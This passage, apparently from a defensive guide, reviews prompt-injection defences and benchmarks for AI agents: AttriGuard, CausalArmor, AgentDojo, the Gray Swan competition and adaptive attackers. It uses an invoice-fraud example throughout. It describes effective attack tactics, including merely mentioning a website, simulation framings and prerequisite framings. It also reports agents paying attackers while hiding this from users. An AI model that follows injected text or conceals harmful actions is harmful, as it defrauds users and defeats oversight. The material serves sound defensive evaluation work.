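The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. After excluding cases that AttriGuard is not meant to handle, He and colleagues had 882 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal from AgentDojo. They tried four standard ways of wording the attack. None succeeded against AttriGuard in the main comparison, but some succeeded more than 75% of the time against undefended agents in the simulated Slack and travel settings.

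The paper reports a loss of about 3% on ordinary tasks, but the effect varied by model and setting. With Llama, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 54.4%, and in the travel setting it fell by about 20 percentage points. Travel tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and each legitimate call has to pass its own replay test. If each had a 2% chance of failing, about 30% of 18-call tasks would have at least one call wrongly blocked. With Gemini, the agent completed more tasks with AttriGuard than without it.

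The paper also reports that AttriGuard roughly doubles token use. This holds for Llama, but Gemini used only about 7% more, because the undefended agent had used tokens to carry out the attacks. Neither figure includes the tokens used by the second model, which rewrites and judges. The time per task does include that model's work. It rose from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama, which is still much faster than CaMeL.

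Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows little about how well it would withstand an attacker who knows how it works. He et al. therefore built an automated attacker that was given the user's task, a description of the defence and a list of the calls the defence had blocked. The attacker had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. AttriGuard used level 3 for this test.

| Defence | Successful adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful adaptive attacks, Llama 3.3 70B |
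|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| MELON | 82.0% | not tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | not tested | 24.6% |

The 6.6% is four cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 16%. The measured rate stayed the same when the attacker had 500 attempts per case. MELON also replays the agent's step, but in the opposite way. It hides the user's request and blocks any call that the agent still makes. Its poor result suggests that replaying a step is not enough to make a defence robust.

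All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The most effective ones gave no commands and only mentioned that the site had more information. An agent doing research may reasonably open such a page, so the call passed the replay test. He et al. argue that the attribution was correct, since visiting the site could be part of the user's task. That is a fair description of the cause, but the attacker still got the agent to visit the site.

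The results may also not hold for newer models. All four models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have released several generations since. A newer model might behave more consistently between the original run and the replay, which would reduce wrongful blocks. It might also be better at inferring the sender's intent from a rewritten email, which would let more attacks through.

### CausalArmor removes one passage at a time

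A month before the AttriGuard paper, researchers at Google and Seoul National University had proposed a cheaper test. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, delete one piece of the context at a time and measure how much less likely the proposed action becomes. For a piece $X$ of the context $C$ and an action $Y$, the measure is

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X),$$

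where $C \setminus X$ is the context without that piece. CausalArmor computes this for the user's request $U$ and for each tool result $S$. It divides each value by the number of tokens in the action, written as a bar over the $\Delta$, and flags a result if

$$\bar\Delta_S(Y) > \bar\Delta_U(Y) - \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is normally zero, so CausalArmor flags any tool result that influenced the action more than the user did.

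In case 1, suppose the assistant proposes the payment with probability 0.90. If the software deletes the employee's request for a summary, the probability might fall to 0.80, which gives the request an influence of about 0.1. If it deletes the email instead, the probability might fall to 0.01, which gives the email an influence of 4.5, so the email dominates.

CausalArmor runs this test only before actions that could do harm, such as sending a message or making a payment. A small open model, Gemma 3 12B, estimates the probabilities in place of the agent's own model and can process all the shortened contexts in one batch. If the test flags a tool result, a larger model removes the instructions from it and keeps the facts. The agent then proposes an action again, and the published algorithm runs that action without a second test.

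Cleaning the tool result does not always stop an attack. In one run, an agent read a file claiming that it had to send a payment before it could see the full contents. The agent noted this as a requirement and looked up the details it needed. It made the payment even after the software had cleaned the file, because its notes still listed the payment as required. CausalArmor therefore also blanks out everything the agent has written to itself since reading the flagged text. This reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%. AttriGuard's replay may have the same problem, because the past actions it keeps fixed include the agent's written reasoning.

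Kim and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with three ways of wording the attack. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three. Time is measured with no attack, relative to an undefended agent.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, no defence | Ordinary tasks, CausalArmor | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CausalArmor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 56.3% | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 1.30 |
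| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4% | 82.5% | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 86.6% | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 1.22 |

The two stronger models lost six or seven percentage points on ordinary tasks, which is more than the paper's claims about preserving usefulness suggest. But PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result, reduced performance more. With it, Gemini 3 Pro completed 77.3% of ordinary tasks and took 1.78 times as long as with no defence.

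In a harder test, a language model played an attacker who could read an online shop's customer conversations and rewrite the product catalogue as they continued. CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. That result is not comparable with AttriGuard's 6.6%, because the attacker that He and colleagues built adapted to the defence as well as the conversation, while this one adapted only to the conversation.

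The paper also gives an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds in a run of $T$ steps with $m$ possible malicious actions:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le T\,m\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right action without the cleaned text, and $\gamma$ measures how much the cleaned text favours the right action over a malicious one. For 20 steps and five malicious actions, the limit is 67% if $\beta+\gamma$ is 5 and less than 0.5% if it is 10. However, the proof assumes that $\gamma$ is positive, meaning that the cleaning has worked, so it doesn't show that an attacker can't get past the cleaning model.

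Deleting one piece at a time can understate the influence of repeated demands. If two emails make the same demand, the agent may obey whichever remains, so deleting either one changes little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread his influence thinly over several texts, but they expect this to be difficult because some passage usually has to trigger the harmful action. They suggest testing groups of passages together in future. AttriGuard avoids this problem by weakening all outside text at once.

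### Actions with more than one cause

Both systems assume that in ordinary work, unlike in an attack, the user's request causes the action and outside text only supplies details. But many legitimate actions would not happen without both. To pay an invoice, for example, an assistant needs the user's request and the account number from the invoice.

This is a problem for CausalArmor even when the supplier is honest. Suppose the employee told the assistant to pay, and the account number appears only in the email. Without the employee's request, the probability of the payment might fall from 0.95 to 0.01, which gives the request an influence of about 4.6. Without the email, the assistant would have to guess the account number. Even if its chance of guessing correctly were one in a million, the email's influence would be about 13.8. CausalArmor would flag the honest invoice because the email has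 more influence than the request. The cleaning model should then leave the account number alone, so the payment could still go through after a delay.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how common and serious this problem is, starting with 29 consequential decisions that agents made during ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's text had the greatest influence in 75.0% of cases when the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, but it shows that outside text can dominate an action without an attack.

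They then built 24 cases in which they could change only the source of one value. In one, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and either the user gives Alice's account number or the agent finds it with a banking tool. The payment, the recipient and the user's permission are the same in both versions. For comparison, the researchers also scored an unauthorised payment to someone called Mallory.

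CausalArmor's code for the influence score was not available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper's description. They calculated the scores with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B:

| Change | Average shift towards "attack", Llama | Average shift towards "attack", Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The value comes from a tool instead of the user, same authorised action | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| The action is unauthorised instead of authorised | 0.53 | 0.46 |

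The harmless change shifted the score in the same direction in all 24 cases with both models. On average, it shifted the score about twice as much as the loss of authorisation did. The score responded to real violations, but no threshold separated them cleanly from legitimate actions. A threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions missed 75.0% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

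These figures cover only the score, not CausalArmor's cleaning step, which could limit the damage from a mistaken flag. The researchers also chose the 24 cases because they allowed this comparison. The figures are still good evidence that a measure of influence can't serve as a measure of permission. The score correctly reflected that the account number had come from the banking tool, but it couldn't reflect that the user had chosen Alice and left the agent to find her account.

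### AttriGuard with authorised and unauthorised actions

AttriGuard should handle this better than a method that deletes text, because its rewriting is meant to preserve Alice's account number. Ahad and colleagues ran it on the same 24 cases, 240 times each with authorised and unauthorised actions. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 36.3 points fewer blocks for unauthorised actions to 14.6 points more. But a useful defence should have blocked far more of the unauthorised actions.

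The reason was how AttriGuard decides which calls need judging. It automatically allows any call that exactly matches one in the replay, and this let through 138 unauthorised actions but only 70 authorised ones. The judging model was stricter with unauthorised actions, blocking 85% of those that reached it compared with 66% of authorised ones, but too few unauthorised actions reached it. The study doesn't establish why the replay matched unauthorised actions so often.

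AttriGuard did better when the researchers had agents work through 14 complete tasks, five times each, with text in the tool results meant to cause a different outcome. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. This may be partly because the researchers had supplied the unauthorised actions in the earlier test, whereas here the agent had to propose them itself. They also used a single attack text, which they didn't adapt to the defence.

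After AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of those runs. AttriGuard also wrongly blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent recovered from none of those blocks. For the invoice firm, a wrongly blocked payment would leave a supplier unpaid, which is better than paying a thief but still needs someone's attention. He et al. suggest asking the user about a suspicious call instead of simply blocking it, which would help here.

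The researchers also found a fault in the version they tested. If AttriGuard's intervention left the agent with only empty results, the next group of tool calls could run without the usual check. This affected 18 of 168 consequential calls in the defended runs, and two of those 18 produced the unauthorised outcome. A small correction to the code fixed the fault, so it is not an objection to causal attribution itself. But it shows why a firm should test whether its defence still works after it has blocked something.

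### False facts without commands

Rewriting can remove the force of a command, but it is designed to leave factual claims unchanged, including false ones. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested AttriGuard with attacks that contain no command. A programming agent had to choose between two software packages. The publisher of one falsely claimed in its description that the other was no longer being developed and that its own package was the successor. The package's other details favoured the competitor.

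AttriGuard stopped only 7 of 131 such attacks that had worked on undefended agents. It also changed 24 of 348 choices between real packages when there was no attack. Its verdict changed 16% of the time on identical inputs. Running an agent with AttriGuard cost 7.3 times as much as running an undefended one, partly because each task consisted of a single decision that needed four extra model calls.

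The failure follows from what AttriGuard measures. The user asked the agent to choose a package by reading the descriptions, so the descriptions were supposed to determine the choice. The agent would make the same choice if the false claim were stated neutrally, so the control effect is small, just as it would be if the claim were true.

Louck and colleagues propose checking "standing", meaning whether the person making a claim is entitled to make it. A publisher may describe its own package but has no standing to announce that a competitor's has been abandoned. The software can check this without verifying the claim itself, because the registry records who publishes each package. Removing sentences that failed this check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks and changed none of the 348 ordinary choices. The high success rate against attacks is partly due to the test's design, since the researchers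 had written the attacks as claims about competitors. The check would not stop a publisher from making a false claim about its own package.

For the invoice firm, such a check would have the same limit as email authentication. It would stop a stranger's claim about the supplier's account, but not one a thief sent from the supplier's own mailbox.

### The three invoices

Causal attribution works best in case 1. The employee asked only for a summary, and the rewritten email says only that someone wants 4,800 euros. The replay should therefore produce a summary and no payment, so AttriGuard would block the payment call. CausalArmor would flag the email, remove the demand and let the assistant try again. Both would do the same if the supplier were honest, so a block isn't evidence of an attack.

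In case 2, the employee has authorised the payment, but the email gives a thief's account number. AttriGuard's rewriting would preserve that number as a fact, and if the replay then proposes the same payment, the call goes ahead. The control effect could be 0.05, the same as for an honest invoice. CausalArmor would probably flag the email, but it would also flag an honest one if the account number appeared nowhere else. A cleaning model would let both payments through if it kept the facts and stop both if it removed account numbers.

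The result could be different if the email insisted on the new account and the assistant had also read the supplier register. Without the insistence, the replay might use the registered number. The judging model would then have to decide between two different calls without seeing the email or the register. A thief can avoid creating this difference by stating the new number without insisting on anything, much as the automated attacker learned to merely mention its website.

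He and colleagues might reply that case 2 is outside the scope of their defence if the employee wanted the agent to use whatever account number the invoice gave. But if the employee meant the supplier's registered account, changing the number was unauthorised, and AttriGuard could still miss the change. Someone has to decide what the employee delegated before the replay result can help determine whether the payment was authorised. The firm should therefore keep comparing every account number with the register, even when a payment survives the replay.

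Case 3 is one of the delegations that He and colleagues exclude. The employee has told the assistant to do whatever the email asks. A rewritten email would still report what the sender wants, so the assistant would still have reason to do it in the replay. It would propose the ordinary payment again, but it could also propose complying with a request for the firm's payroll, which the employee's order did not cover.

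CausalArmor has the opposite difficulty, because its cleaning model removes instructions, and here the employee wanted the assistant to follow the instructions. In one run that Kim and colleagues describe, a user told an agent to read a landlord's notice and follow it precisely. The notice announced a rent increase of 100, and an attacker had added a demand for a payment to someone else. The cleaning model removed the demand and kept the increase, and the agent then looked up the scheduled rent payment to raise it. This was the right outcome, but the influence score could not have produced it alone, since both passages came from the same file. The cleaning model had to identify which passage a tenant would expect in a landlord's notice.

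## Measuring how often an agent can be steered

Even with a delegation rule, limits on payments and perhaps a replay test, the firm will want to know how often a stranger can still steer its assistant. Developers usually measure this with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends on who attacked, what they knew, how often they could try and what the testers counted as success. An agent that fails 2% of the time in one test may therefore be easier to steer than one that fails 20% of the time in another.

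### Designing a test

The firm could test its own assistant like this:

1. Choose ordinary tasks, such as summarising the day's mail and paying the invoices that are due.
2. Take the injection points from the inventory of channels. Each should be a place where a stranger could really write, such as the body of an email or the reference line of a bank transfer.
3. Define the forbidden outcomes so that software can check them. Two examples are any payment during a task that asked only for a summary, and any payment to an account outside the supplier register.
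4. Decide what the attacker knows. A stranger may have only the firm's address, while a dishonest former employee may have a copy of the delegation rule.
5. Decide how many times the attacker may try, and whether he sees what the assistant did each time.
6. Run the same tasks without an attack.

Researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who differ in step 4 and for those who differ in step 5, so *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, and an iterative-adaptive attacker revises his text after watching the agent respond to it. A static attack makes a single pass with text written in advance.

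Three rates summarise the results. For a run $\tau$, let $\Phi_u(\tau)$ be 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 if it did not, and let $\Phi_a(\tau)$ be the same for the attacker's goal. With $N$ attacked runs $\tau'_i$ and $M$ clean runs $\tau_j$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi_a(\tau'_i), \qquad \text{UA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi_u(\tau'_i), \qquad \text{BU} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \Phi_u(\tau_j).$$

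The three measures are the attack success rate, the utility under attack and the benign utility. An agent that stops work whenever it reads something odd has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Something close to this happened when He, Wang and colleagues retrained a small Llama model in two ways on the same collection of attacks. Attacks succeeded against one version in at most 15.0% of tests and against the other in 25.0%, but the first completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 29.9% for the second and 40.2% for the original model.

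### AgentDojo and its fixed attack

Many results in earlier sections come from the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 that became the usual early test for injection. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how to report such a test. Reflection, which develops open models, ran its own model Beam and ten others through 97 clean tasks and 949 attacked ones. It also measured the effect of a short policy in the developer's instructions telling the agent to treat tool results as data. These are six of the models:

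| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 60.8% | 50.1% | 0.3% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 87.6% | 86.9% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 75.3% | 62.9% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 83.5% | 51.2% | 1.1% |

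Nemotron 3 Ultra resisted more attacks than Beam, but Reflection attributes part of that to Nemotron completing so few tasks of any kind. The attack and the assigned task can also both succeed in the same run, as when an assistant pays a thief and then gives the employee a perfect summary.

Even with no successes in 949 runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, assuming the runs were a random sample of such attacks. By the same arithmetic, the invoice firm would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to claim a rate below 1% with the same confidence.

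All 949 attacks used one template, a message that poses as the user and asks the agent to do something else first. The table is therefore good evidence about that message but weak evidence about what an attacker might write after reading the policy.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

People can invent attacks that no template contains. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to steer agents and succeeded 8,648 times. The competition covered 13 models and 41 scenarios. The agent called tools in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen with mouse and keyboard in eight.

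In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The harmful action is close to the agent's ordinary work, as in most scenarios.

Two judges decided whether an attack succeeded. The first was ordinary software that checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. The second scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, meaning the reply gave no sign of the injection or the harmful action. Most scenarios used both judges, but seven used only the first and two used only the second.

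The organisers required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply. Most agents keep a log of their tool calls, but few people have the patience to check a long one. In case 1, if the attack were concealed, the employee would receive a summary of the mail that did not mention the payment.

This requirement also lowers the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second judge in about 53% of those, for an overall success rate of 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5%. It passed the second judge in 23.7% of the attempts where it took the forbidden action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of all attempts. For a firm worried about losing 4,800 euros, the 2% is the more relevant figure, because the money is gone whether or not the assistant mentions it. The 0.5% is a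 better estimate of how often the firm would lose the money without the employee noticing.

The success rate depends just as much on the denominator. Participants could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The organisers divided successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% over the whole competition. Dividing by only the 67,634 submitted attacks would have given 12.8%.

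Unlike a real attacker, participants saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they could not win the agent's trust over several messages. The organisers also switched off thinking, or chain of thought, for all but three models, which may have made some models easier to steer. When the organisers later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with thinking and 35% without.

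Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates are averages over attempts by people of very different skill, including clumsy first tries. The most widely effective attack told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Minor variations of it, all written by one person, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone with that person's skill and the same information could do much better than the average participant.

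### Several rates for one model

The competition also produced other measures of the same models. The organisers collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them against all the models. They also counted the scenarios in which anyone had ever succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, which used what Gray Swan calls "very strong" attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has at least six published rates:

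| What the testers counted | Rate for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% |
| One very strong attack | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 10 very strong attacks | 33.6% |
| At least one success in 100 very strong attacks | 63% |
| Competition scenarios in which anyone ever succeeded | 35.1% |

All six can be correct. A developer who wanted to reassure customers could quote the first, and a competitor could quote the fifth.

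### Later rounds and newer models

The models in the competition date from 2025. Gray Swan has since held further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI. By November, it had also organised a three-week bounty for attacks on finished agent products. These attacks should be more realistic than attacks on models in a prepared conversation.

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests. For the card of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a benchmark it had developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely, and it replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly mastered, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better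 at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic helped build this benchmark, but that alone can't easily explain a fivefold or tenfold difference between developers. Claude models had also done best in the public competition.

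In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's article on the result is titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, the result would be compatible with up to 2.3% of such scenarios being vulnerable. Yet role spoofing by Edelman and colleagues steered the same model more than 95% of the time on everyday tasks. Even allowing for the freedom their attacker had, the gap between 0.2% and 95% suggests that neither figure should be treated as a property of the model.

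The rate also depends on what the agent is doing. An attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, according to the news site VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and in 57.1% with them. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The environments and the attacker may have differed between the two models' coding tests, so the results don't show that the later model is worse at coding safely.

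TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in OpenAI's results. GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack arrived directly in the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. The result for direct attacks is of little use to the invoice firm, because its attackers write emails. Results for GPT-5.6 or Opus 5 also don't carry over to later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which need their own tests.

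### Repeated attempts

The earlier calculation about fifty emails sent past a filter applies to any attack success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For the competition's lowest rate, $p = 0.005$, and 100 attempts give

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39.$$

So a model that resists 99.5% of attempts would fall to a patient attacker about 39% of the time. Several of the published results make it possible to compare this formula with what happened:

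| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Anthropic's benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Anthropic's benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

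The measured rate is lower every time, and the gap widens with the number of attempts. The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that in one scenario out of 200 every attack works, and in the others none does. The average rate is 0.5%, but a hundred attempts at each scenario still break only one in 200. More generally, if $p$ varies between scenarios with average $\bar p$, then

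$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^n,$$

because the first attempts tend to find the easy scenarios and leave the hard ones.

Other kinds of dependence favour the attacker, who can learn from his failures and reuse what works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A thief who has found an email that works can send it to every firm that uses the same assistant, and his next attempt has a far better chance than 0.5%. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 39%.

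The average number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. If a thousand attempts each have a 0.5% chance of success, five succeed on average. Those five may be spread over five firms, or they may all hit one firm whose assistant has a particular weakness. An insurer covering many firms could work with the average, but a single firm also needs to know whether its own assistant has such a weakness.

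Reflection reports how often attacks on Beam succeeded, both per attempt and per scenario. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. In tests of indirect injection, individual attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts could find a successful attack in most scenarios. Reflection cautions against comparing Beam with other models on this test, because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models.

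### Attackers who study the defence

Persistence matters more when the attacker designs attempts around the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against injection and some against jailbreaking. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

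The method is a loop in which the attacker proposes several texts, tries them, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. People can run this loop, and so can a program, using search or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Nasr and colleagues organised a competition in which more than 500 people together succeeded in every scenario, while the static attacks succeeded in none.

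Two of the defences rely on wording, as Reflection's policy does. One marks part of the text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search raised this to more than 95% for both. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's request, so repeating the request did not help. Reflection's policy cut successful attacks on Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%, but a similar search might undo much of that, and Reflection makes no claim about attackers who adapt to the policy.

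Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, which few thieves have, and chose the method most likely to work against each defence. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and did not measure how much effort it took. A defence that stops ordinary thieves may still be worth having if it costs little, but its developer should claim only that it stops known attacks. AttriGuard's developers also tested it against an adaptive attacker, and that result is more informative than the zero success rate they measured for standard attacks.

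### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often report how many successful attacks they found and trained their model to resist. He, Wang and colleagues tested whether a bigger collection of attacks produces a better defence. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282.

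The researchers then retrained two small models on each collection, once by imitating correct behaviour and once by reinforcement learning. They attacked every retrained model with three methods it had not seen, on 40 AgentDojo tasks, and recorded the most successful of the three:

| Model and type of retraining | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
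| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but in two of these the difference is only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates are high by design. The experiment shows that thousands of additional attacks may bring no visible benefit, but it does not establish that they make a model worse.

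He, Wang and colleagues think the reason is repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by reusing it. Both attackers also had incentives to vary their texts, but these were based on wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its incentive by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant sentences.

To measure how often attacks repeated the trick itself, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring strategies, and another model rated from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from a separate source. This score should have risen as the collection of attacks grew if the new attacks kept adding strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama, and PISmith's stopped rising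 early in training. PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards attacks that the list cannot yet explain, and its score reached about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. The scores are only a rough measure of variety, because language models wrote the descriptions and gave the ratings, and the separate attacks were all of one kind.

Few developers publish anything comparable. *AutoPI* (2026) describes another automated attacker that aims for variety. It notes that Google rewards new techniques when testing Gemini 4 but has not released figures on how many techniques its tests cover.

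### Mapping what a test leaves out

To say how much a test covers, researchers need a list of the ways to attack. They can't simply try every text, since there are about $10^{250}$ possible sequences of 50 tokens. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, instead classify attacks by what they change to make a model comply. Their map, PIAtlas, has six classes:

- the instruction itself;
- its apparent source, as when an email imitates a system message;
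- how easily an inspection would recognise it;
- the reason given for complying;
- the situation the model is supposed to be in, such as a simulation;
- the form that the response has to take.

One study merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 different attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them. Most attacks combined several techniques from only a few classes. Common agent benchmarks covered only part of this range, and people competing to attack an email assistant preferred methods that those benchmarks underrepresent. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark mainly because the benchmark contains few of the attacks that people choose when trying to win.

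Damianakis and Psounis hypothesize that their six classes are complete, but a new attack could refute this. The map also covers only injected instructions, so a test could include all six classes and still miss the false account number in case 2. The firm should add such cases itself, varying the wording and the position of the number.

### Questions to ask about a success rate

1. What counted as success? Did the agent have to complete the harmful action, and did its reply also have to hide it?
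2. What did the testers divide by: all attempts, submitted attacks, or scenarios?
3. How many attempts did the attacker have, and what was the chance of at least one success?
4. Who attacked: a fixed list of texts, a program that revised them, or people with a reason to win?
5. Did the attacker know how the defence worked and see the agent's responses?
6. How many different techniques did the attacks use, and how many were rewordings of one another?
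7. Did the attacker's goals include small changes to the user's own task and false facts without commands?
8. Were the model, thinking setting, tools and safeguards the same as in the product on offer?
9. Did the attacks arrive through the channels that strangers can write to in this deployment?
10. How many ordinary tasks did the agent complete, both with and without an attack?
11. How many cases did the test include, and how high could the true rate be given that number?
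12. Who chose the attacks, and did they have an interest in the result?

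## Finding out after an incident who steered the agent

The firm can use a success rate to estimate how often strangers might steer its assistant, but someone has to investigate to find out who was behind a particular payment. It would be a mistake to begin by assuming an attack. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents, separates attacks that researchers demonstrated from incidents in the wild. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only two of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 of which had no attacker.

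In one of the catalogue's cases, a user had told an assistant running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, only to suggest which emails to delete. When the assistant shortened its context, it lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. The catalogue probably misses some injections, because an attack that leaves the user with a normal-looking answer may go unnoticed. Still, finding a suspicious email doesn't establish that it caused the agent's action.

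### The investigation in order

1. Preserve the record. Before anyone restarts or updates the assistant, copy the full context that the model received at each step and the log of tool calls and results. Also copy the standing instructions, tool descriptions and saved memory, and note the exact model version and its settings.
2. Find where the harmful goal or argument first appears. Work back from the payment to the first mention of paying. Then do the same for the amount and the account number, which may have come from somewhere else.
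3. Identify who could write there, using the inventory of channels. If the passage is one of the assistant's own notes, find the session in which it saved the note and repeat step 2.
4. Replay the step many times with and without that text, on the same model and with the payment tool disconnected from the bank.
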